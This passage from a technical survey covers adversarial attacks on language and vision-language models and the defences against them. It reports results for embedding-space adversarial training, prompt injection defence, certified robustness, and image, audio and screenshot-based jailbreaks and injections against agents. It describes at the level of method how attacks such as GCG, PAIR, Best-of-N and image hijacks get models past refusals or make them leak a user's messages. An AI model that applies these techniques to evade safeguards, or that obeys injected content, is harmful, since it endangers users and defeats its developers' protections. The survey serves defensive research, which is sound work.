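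The radius ε sets the strength of the training attack. If it is too small, the model has little to learn from. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, larger radii increased robustness but reduced usefulness. The number of attack steps can also limit the attack's strength. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits the attack only by the number of steps, which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

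Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant, CAPO, that can be trained without ordinary conversations. It raises the model's preference for refusing by a fixed margin over the original model's. The loss is lowest at that margin, so training does not push the model to drift further.

### Cost and results

Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT and CAPO with R2D2, which trains a model against GCG suffixes. R2D2 runs only five rounds of GCG per update to save time, but it still takes 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a whole training run, R2D2 takes about 166 million passes, roughly 300 times as many as CAPO (553,000) and 700 times as many as CAT (234,000). Part of this difference comes from R2D2's longer training on larger batches.

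The table shows results before and after training with CAT, on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversations out of ten.

| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | MT-Bench score |
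|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8 billion | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Training on embedding attacks clearly reduced GCG's success, even though GCG's inputs lie far outside the training radius. The attacks were essential to this reduction, since fine-tuning with the CAPO objective but without attacks changed GCG's success by only one request each on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. The attacks can also take very little compute. A version of CAPO with a single attack step cut GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 points.

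Protection against PAIR was less consistent, with no improvement on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral. The choice of objective seems to matter, because PAIR never succeeded on Phi-3-Mini when the model was trained with CAPO instead.

An embedding attack with no size limit still broke every trained model, so the training did not eliminate adversarial soft prompts. It isn't clear whether adversarial text became rarer or only harder for GCG to find, since GCG often misses working prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

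The measured loss of usefulness depends on whether the test is formatted as a chat. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by less than four points on the standard version, which omits the markers that identify a chat. With those markers included, the original Zephyr model refused none of the 5,700 questions, while the trained Zephyr refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

The models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands, as most harmful requests in the training data are. The R2D2 model, for example, would refuse to tell a story when commanded to but agree when asked politely. On 40 harmless commands, the share that Phi-3-Mini answered fell from 97.5% to 65% after CAT. The R2D2 model answered 42.5%.

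### Attacks that reword the request

PAIR's success on some of these models suggested that training on small embedding changes leaves gaps. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) tested for such gaps with seven attacks. On its reproduction of CAT on Zephyr, at least one attack worked for 67.5% of requests, although GCG alone worked for only 12.5%. Most of the successful attacks reworded the request. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests before CAT and 70% after it.

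MixAT closes much of this gap by combining text and embedding attacks. It first rewords a harmful request using PAP, a set of persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. The training attack therefore searches around many phrasings instead of only the original one. The results for Zephyr show what each part contributes:

| Training attack | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one of seven attacks |
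|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 12.5% | 25% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Rewording only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Rewording or embeddings, in separate batches | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Embeddings on top of rewording (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% |

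Training on reworded requests and training on embedding attacks protect against different things, and using both matters more than how they are combined. Applying the embedding attack to the reworded requests, instead of alternating between the two, stopped attacks on only three more of the 40 requests. Adding GCG suffixes stopped attacks on another three but made training about eight times as expensive. MixAT's 0% attack success rate against PAP is unsurprising because it trained on PAP. PAIR is a better test because MixAT did not train on it.

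The PAIR results also show how much such tests vary. Xhonneux and colleagues report a PAIR success rate of 10% on their trained Zephyr model and 60% on R2D2. Dékány and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 42.5% on the released CAT model and 7.5% on R2D2. PAIR's strength depends on the language model that writes the prompts and on the judge, so a single low rate is weak evidence of robustness.

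Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain the remaining failures by separating two sources of error. Training may miss the worst perturbation near a given request, or it may never include a request like the one an attacker uses. Embedding attacks address only the first problem, so a trained model can refuse an optimised string but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. To widen coverage, the researchers had a diffusion language model write prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer, kept the best 16 of 1,000 for each request and ran embedding attacks on those. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

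Training can also concentrate on the hardest examples. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. At one setting, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 would get 12% and 88% of the weight instead of half each. On Mistral, this weighting reduced average attack success from 10% to under 6% for CAT and from 44% to 21% for CAPO. These averages cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAP or PAIR, the attacks that had exposed CAT's main weakness.

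### A theory for linear transformers

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a link between embedding radius and resistance to suffixes in a much simpler model, a linear transformer with one simplified attention layer and an embedding matrix W. The prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w · xᵢ. The model has to predict the label of a new list without being told w.

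During training, the attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, before the model embeds them. These M examples play the part of an adversarial suffix. The expected squared error R under this attack satisfies

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound. Intuitively, an input change of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, and a large enough ε covers that movement.

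The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The inputs and the task weights w follow normal distributions.
- The attention weights start from a particular pattern.
- The embedding has no more dimensions than the input.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself.

The error may not fall even when its upper bound does, and the O(1) term does not shrink as ε grows. The main limitation is that the test-time attacker can shift each example slightly in any direction. The theorem therefore relates one continuous attack to another and does not cover the large jumps between tokens that distinguish text from continuous inputs.

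The bound also suggests that small radii have little effect. With W held fixed, a radius of half the smallest singular value increases the denominator by only 6%, while a radius of twice the smallest singular value makes it 17 times as large. It is unclear how the radii used on real language models compare with the smallest singular value.

Fu and Wang used the theorem to modify CAT, adding a penalty for uneven singular values. They measured usefulness as the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model. With the penalty, this win rate after training rose from 37% to 65% on Vicuna and from 16% to 29% on Mistral, but fell from 46% to 30% on Llama-3.1. These results are weak support for the theory. The researchers also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could preserve usefulness, and changing the strength of the penalty had little effect.

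The results for ordinary CAT are more informative. Across six models, GCG's success rate fell from 11–85% to 3–24%. The win rate also fell, by 14 to 75 percentage points, which is a much greater loss of usefulness than the exam scores had indicated.

### A negative result for prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried using embedding attacks to train Llama-3.1-8B against prompt injection, so that it would ignore instructions hidden in the data it was processing. Their baseline was a model they had trained on simple injections written in advance.

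For the embedding attack, they added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow it. They tried three placements with each step count, for six configurations in total. They then tested all of the models on 9,160 cases with six fixed injection templates, and counted the attack as successful on a case if any template worked.

| Training | Attack success | Exam score (MMLU-Pro) | Maths score (GSM8K) |
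|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random positions, 5 / 10 steps | 7.0% / 4.4% | 45.3% / 40.4% | 82.6% / 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 / 10 steps | 3.3% / 2.2% | 45.2% / 25.9% | 83.0% / 69.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 / 10 steps | 4.4% / 2.2% | 46.7% / 38.9% | 83.5% / 80.4% |

No configuration did better than fixed text. More attack steps improved security but reduced usefulness, and the two configurations that came closest to the baseline lost 8 and 21 points on the exam.

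The baselines help explain why this result differs from that of Xhonneux and colleagues. They compared CAT with models that had no such training, against which GCG often succeeded. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared embedding attacks with a method that had already reduced attack success to 1.8%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

The test also favoured the model trained on fixed text, because the test attacks were fixed templates too. Against a genetic search with 800 attempts per case, that model failed in 89.1% of cases. The embedding-trained models have no published results against attacks that adapt to the model, so they could do better or worse there. The experiment shows that training on embedding attacks did not help against simple injections, but it does not show whether such training would help against optimised ones.

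The training objective may also have contributed. Chen, Peng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes good responses more likely than bad ones while keeping the model close to its undefended version. DPO measures that closeness on the attacked input, where the undefended model behaves badly. CAPO instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the unperturbed request, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that including the attack made training unstable. *SecPO* makes a similar change for text attacks, using the undefended model's behaviour on data without an injection. This change cut attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, but the embedding experiments did not include it.

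Prompt injection may also be a harder problem for this kind of training. A model can answer every jailbreak attack with the same refusal, but when it faces an injection it still has to complete the user's task using the surrounding data. Training it to ignore strange vectors could damage its ability to read that data. The lack of a size limit on the vectors is a less likely cause, since Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also trained without one.

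Training on text turned out to be practical. Chen, Peng and colleagues had a language model write and refine injections, with 240 attempts for each training example. This avoids the slow token search that originally motivated training on embeddings. Training the 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. The genetic search's success rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2% with DPO and to 12.3% with the new objective.

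### Guarantees over token edits

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Because text is discrete, a developer can in principle get a guarantee by checking every allowed input. For a 20-token prompt, a developer could check all of the roughly one million single-token changes, but there are about 475 billion two-token changes. A colour image has far too many versions to check, even if each pixel value can move by only one level.

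Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used randomised smoothing to obtain guarantees without checking every input. They built detectors for harmful requests, ran each detector on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and recorded the share p that it flagged. If an attacker's edits barely change the distribution of altered copies, they cannot change p much either.

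For images, the random alteration is usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance d, the share of noisy copies that still get the right answer is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that goes by majority vote is therefore safe up to a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

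For text, the alteration can be to mask each token with probability β. Two prompts that differ in d tokens look the same only if the masks cover all d positions, which happens with probability βᵈ. In the worst case, every other copy flips, so the share judged harmful is at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

Suppose the detector flags every masked copy of the original prompt, so that p = 1. With β = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote would therefore give no protection against even one edit. Masking half the tokens would raise the guarantee for one edit to 50%, but would also hide half the request from the detector. This problem is smaller with Gaussian noise, because two slightly different images produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies.

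To get a useful guarantee, Chen, Wei and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0046%, so the detector flags a prompt if about 46 in a million altered copies look harmful. They chose this value using harmless benchmark prompts, so the rate of false alarms on other prompts is uncertain. On 50 harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o was safe against an average of 2.00 token changes with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. Each guarantee took a million runs of the detector and holds with 99% confidence. With a threshold of 10% or 50%, this average fell to zero in the configurations they checked.

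| | Image certificate (worked example) | Text certificate (measured average) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | Any change up to a total distance of 1.16 | Any replacement of about 2 tokens |
| Relative size | About 1% of the distance between two typical photographs | A tenth of a 20-token request |
| Share of altered copies needed | 50% | 0.0046% |

An attacker who spreads the distance of 1.16 evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by less than one brightness level. The image certificate therefore covers changes that nobody would notice, while the text certificate can cover the replacement of important words.

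A text certificate should not cover edits that change whether a request is harmful. If replacing three words makes a harmful request harmless, a correct detector should stop flagging it after those edits. Chen, Wei and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens carry the harmful meaning of each request, and estimated that a correct detector could be safe against at most 2.12 changes on average. The GPT-4o detector nearly reached this limit.

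Safety is harder to guarantee against longer attacks. The researchers added padding to each prompt and randomised everything after its first ten tokens, masking a quarter of the tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B was then safe against 6.57 token changes on average. At this masking rate and threshold, the formula cannot guarantee safety against more than seven changes, however good the detector is, and GCG normally controls 20 tokens.

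Chen, Wei and colleagues also attacked several defended chat models with an improved form of GCG that optimises 20 tokens against the model and its defence together. Models with fixed defences, such as filters for unnatural text, had almost no robustness. Those with defences that randomly alter the prompt still refused in 62% to 88% of cases. The researchers consider these rates overestimates, because randomness makes it harder for the attack to find prompts that work. The certificates do not establish how robust these defences are, because they cover only a few token changes and apply to a detector, not to a chat model's answers.

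## Continuous image inputs to language models

Ordinary chat services do not accept soft prompts, but many accept images. In many open models, an image reaches the language model as a series of vectors that need not match any token's embedding. Uploading an image can therefore give an attacker some of the freedom of an embedding attack.

### From pixels to vectors

Developers often build a vision-language model by joining a trained vision encoder to a trained language model. A projector between them converts the encoder's features into vectors that enter the language model alongside the text embeddings.

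Carlini and colleagues attacked three designs. MiniGPT-4 connects an unchanged encoder to an unchanged language model, Vicuna, and only part of that connection was trained. LLaVA uses a single linear layer as the projector and a fine-tuned version of Vicuna. LLaMA Adapter feeds image information into the language model's inner layers.

Every step from the pixels to the output has a derivative. If x is the image, E the encoder and P the projector, the language model receives h = P(E(x)), and the gradient for the pixels is

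∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ₕL

J contains the partial derivative of each number in h with respect to each pixel value. The attacker computes ∇ₕL as for a soft prompt, then backpropagates it through the projector and the encoder to the pixels. The attacker can then run PGD on the pixels as on an image classifier, without ranking tokens or rounding the result to text.

An image still gives an attacker less freedom than a soft prompt of the same length. MiniGPT-4 turns a 224×224 colour image into 32 vectors. In the version with 13 billion parameters, each vector has 5,120 numbers, so the 32 vectors have 163,840, while the image has only 150,528 values. Most combinations of 32 vectors therefore correspond to no image.

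### Images succeeded where text had failed

For the image attack, Carlini and colleagues used the same toxic phrases and the same source of harmless conversations as in their text experiments. They started from random noise and ran up to 500 steps of PGD to make the model begin its response with the target phrase. The bound on the perturbation was too large to limit the attack. They then measured the ℓ2 distortion, the straight-line distance between the starting and final images.

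| Model | Attack success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224×224 image, these distances equal 0.6 to 2.6 brightness levels per value. Smaller changes might also have worked, because the attack stopped at the first success and did not minimise the distortion. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the distortions differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5.

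Text attacks with up to 30 tokens had succeeded on Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. On MiniGPT-4, which contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, PGD found a sequence of vectors that led to the phrases every time. Safety training had evidently not removed Vicuna's ability to produce them.

This does not prove that any text leads to the same output. Text can supply only vectors from the embedding table, and a model could in principle behave safely on every combination of those but fail on vectors in between. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tried to make an image whose vectors matched those of a given sentence, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. An earlier group had failed in the same way. These failures suggest that images and text reach different regions of the embedding space.

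Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about text therefore remained open until GCG found working prompts.

### One image for many requests

An attack that needs a new image for every phrase is less useful than one image that weakens refusals in general. Qi and colleagues made such an image using 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They minimised

L(x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x)

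Qi and colleagues optimised the image without using any instructions. They then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judged the answers by hand. They also paired it with 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the outputs with a classifier.

| Input alongside the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
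|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% |
| 32 adversarial tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% |

The effect extended well beyond the content of the 66 sentences, which contained no instructions for crimes. But MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, because it complied with about half of the requests in two categories even when the image was harmless. LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which had stronger safety training, is a better test, and adversarial images raised its share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%.

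The text attack took more computation but ended with a higher loss than even the image whose perturbation was limited to 16/255. It still matched that image at eliciting toxic continuations and beat it at eliciting disinformation, but it made the model less willing to help with violence than it was with no attack.

Both attacks controlled 32 positions, so the number of positions cannot explain why the image attack did better. The image attack had far more choices at each position, and gradients made those choices easier to search. The text attack, AutoPrompt, was also old, and it did much worse than GCG at producing exact strings in Zou and colleagues' experiments. Qi and colleagues warned that better discrete optimisation might narrow the gap.

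### Exact control and weakened refusals

Bailey and colleagues compared adversarial images with GCG text suffixes on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They tested each attack on three goals: making the model output one exact string whatever the user asked, making it copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker, and making it comply with harmful requests. They rounded the images' pixels to whole brightness levels, then tested every image and suffix on inputs they had not used in the optimisation.

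| Attack | Exact string | Leaked message | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, no bound | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG, 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Adversarial images were far better than adversarial text at making the model produce an exact output, but only slightly better at weakening refusals. On harmful requests, the text attack GCG even outperformed the unbounded image. Bailey and colleagues suspect that images with a loose bound overfitted to the affirmative opening, so the model produced that opening without answering the request.

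Making a model produce an exact string takes more control than making it comply, because many different answers count as compliance. The strict scoring also widened the gap. Most of GCG's outputs contained the target string but continued with extra tokens, so they counted as failures. GCG would have scored above 50% under Carlini and colleagues' criterion, which accepts the phrase anywhere in the output.

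The image attack may have had an advantage in this experiment because it controlled more input positions. Bailey and colleagues gave GCG 32 tokens because they understood LLaVA to turn an image into 32 vectors. But LLaVA's encoder divides a 224×224 image into 256 patches of 14×14 pixels, and a linear layer then projects each patch separately, which does not reduce their number. If LLaVA passed all 256 to the language model, the image attack controlled eight times as many positions as GCG.

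An optimised image can also be less effective than the text it imitates. Bailey and colleagues optimised images to reproduce the effect of a written instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. With the written instruction, the model's answers were consistent with Rome on all 20 test questions. The rate was 85% with the best image and 5% with an image whose pixel changes were limited to 8/255.

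### Random changes instead of gradients

If images are easier to attack than text mainly because gradients work well on pixels, the gap should shrink or disappear when the attacker uses no gradients. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that can test this. It randomly changes a harmful request, sends the result to the model and repeats until an answer is harmful or the attempts run out.

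For text, the attack scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters. For images, it displays the request as words and varies the font, colour, size, position and background. For audio, it varies properties such as the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request, and adds noise or music. Hughes and colleagues used the same 159 requests for all three input types and checked apparent successes by hand.

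| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The image and audio attacks and the text attack on GPT-4o had up to 7,200 attempts per request. The other two text figures are for 10,000 attempts. Images were consistently less effective than text on the same model, whereas Qi and colleagues found the opposite with gradient-based attacks. This supports the view that much of the advantage of images in white-box attacks comes from the optimiser.

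However, the random changes are not equally strong in each medium. A model may also misread words in a picture, and Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o's low-detail image setting. Some image attacks may therefore have failed because the model misread the text rather than because it refused more firmly.

The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts N:

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text attacks succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.28. Image attacks succeeded on 33% after 7,200 attempts. If their success grew at the same rate, they would need about 1.6 million attempts to reach 78%. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts over only a tenfold increase in attempts, so this estimate only roughly indicates how many more attempts image attacks need.

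### Safety training and readable content

Even without gradients, images can get past refusals that hold for text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested matched text and image versions of several attacks on six models. In one attack, the model had to decode the request using a key, and in another, it had to work out the harmful concepts from riddles. They scored the coded requests by the best of five attempts.

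| Model | Coded request, text | Coded request, image | Riddles, text | Riddles, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | no result | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

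The 30-percentage-point gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 does not depend on tiny pixel changes, so the continuity of image inputs is unlikely to be the cause. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies, including one in which safety fine-tuning on text alone was not enough for vision-language models.

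But the coded request made little difference on three of the other models, and riddles worked better as text on every model with results for both formats. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the visual riddles being ambiguous, which led models to misunderstand them more often. Image attacks that fail for this reason could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

How developers join the two networks may also matter. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compared several open models and found more unsafe answers in those whose image and text embeddings lay further apart. This gap appeared when developers first trained the models to handle images, and it persisted through later fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that refusals learned from text are less reliable when embeddings differ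 from those of text.

Some image attacks put the request in the picture as readable words. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tried this with 313 harmful requests. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma-3-4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V, a model that reasons before answering. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, the same kind of attack reached 46% on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same developer.

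Adding a picture does not by itself weaken refusals. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests sent as plain text and to none sent with an unrelated harmless image. A collage that combined parts of the request with other pictures raised the rate to 28.4%.

To test which features of such collages matter, Chen and colleagues swapped the accompanying scenes between requests so that they no longer matched the subject. This lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 percentage points but had no significant effect on the other four models. On Gemma-3-4B, collages that differed in padding and borders had success rates of 60% and 41%. These attacks depend on visible content and layout, so a defence against faint pixel changes would probably not stop them.

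### Audio inputs

Sound is also continuous, but attacks on it differ in some ways from attacks on images. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020) reviews attacks on speech recognition systems. These systems usually filter the recording, cut it into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extract features with hand-designed formulas. The network then carries information from one frame to the next, so an attacker has to optimise all the frames together.

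Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks optimised with gradients almost never transferred to other speech recognition systems. The attacks failed even between two systems with the same design, training data and initial random seeds. A continuous input helps an attacker who can compute gradients on the target, but an attacker without them may still fail.

Some attacks on language models that accept speech need no gradients. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared written and spoken versions of a jailbreak that embeds the request in a story. Speech raised the success rate from 44% to 58% on GPT-4o Realtime for one set of requests, and from 73% to 86% on Gemini 2.0 Flash for another. On Qwen2.5-Omni, speech was slightly less effective than text but still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

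An attack's success can depend more on the kind of audio attack than on whether it uses audio or text. According to *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025), two earlier methods that insert or edit speech succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13% and 23% of cases, while attacks that combine speech with other sounds succeeded in 65%. A separate guard model that screens the audio reduced the earlier methods' success rates to 0% and 3%, though its developers had not trained it on them.

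### Whether images are still the weaker entrance

Images are probably still the easier route for an attacker who has the weights and wants exact control over the output, but the matched comparisons behind this judgement date from 2023, and token searches have improved since. For an attacker without the weights, neither images nor text is the easier route on every model. Text was the stronger route under random changes, while the results for coded requests and riddles depended on the model and the puzzle.

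Images matter more for agents, which act on a user's behalf and often work from screenshots. An attacker who controls part of a web page can reach the model without the user's help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which attacks that imperceptibly changed less than 5% of a page's pixels succeeded in 67% of cases. Letting the agent reflect or explore several plans sometimes made the attack more successful by giving the altered content more chances to influence the agent's reasoning.

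Visible deception can work as well. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted fake interface elements, such as forged system alerts, into 1,083 tasks involving websites, desktop programs, phones, documents and videos. The attack success rate reached 88% across nine models. An attacker needs no gradients, and the alerts work through their meaning, as a deceptive sentence would.

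Developers' figures suggest that attack success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reports that hidden instructions never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two settings differ in their tasks and in what the agent can do, not only in whether it sees images, so the gap does not measure the effect of continuous inputs.

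Later models have done much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. On the security firm Gray Swan's general benchmark of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind. These results show that a graphical interface need not be easy to attack in practice, but they do not show how well the models would resist pixel changes optimised with access to their weights.

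## Images converted to discrete tokens

Some models convert an image to tokens from a finite vocabulary before processing it. The attacker can still change each pixel slightly, but the rest of the model receives only the tokens. Comparing these models with ones that process pixels directly comes close to a controlled test of how discreteness affects robustness, because the attacker has the same continuous input in both cases and only the form in which the model receives it differs.

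### Thermometer encoding

Researchers first made image inputs discrete as a defence. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7. A small change in brightness either leaves the code unchanged or flips a whole entry. Buckman and colleagues wanted this to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

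The encoding also removes the gradient. The code is constant between thresholds, where its slope is zero, and jumps at each threshold, where its slope is undefined. PGD on pixels therefore has no gradient to follow. The defence's developers instead attacked it with a method that searches over the encoded values, and used the same method for adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

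### Approximate gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this gain came from a weak attack. Their own attack runs the defended model exactly as it is, including the encoding. Only when computing the gradient does it replace the encoding with a smoother function that resembles it. For entry k of an l-level thermometer code, they replaced the jump with a ramp:

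min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp has a slope of 1 when the pixel value x is above the threshold k/l and 0 when x is below it. When x is 0.66, the pixel's approximate gradient is the sum of the gradients for the first six entries.

The simplest version of this method is the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it did nothing. If g is the rounding step and f is the rest of the model, the attacker uses

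∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it is accurate enough on average to lead to an adversarial example.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Classifier | Original attack | Approximate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

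In the same study, a classifier given ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding made the trained classifier less robust. This is probably because its developers had trained it against the weak attack, which did little to prepare it for strong ones.

In the original evaluation, adversarial images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so these results already showed that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples.

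Athalye and colleagues also argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Thermometer encoding did not provide even a lasting slowdown of that size, because a better gradient estimate removed most of the difficulty of attacking it.

### When rounding pixels works

Discrete inputs can still protect a model if an attacker cannot easily push them from one value to another. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded pixels to a few brightness levels before passing the images to ordinary classifiers not trained on rounded images. They attacked this defense with approximate gradients.

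| Images | Levels per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256 | 99.2% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |

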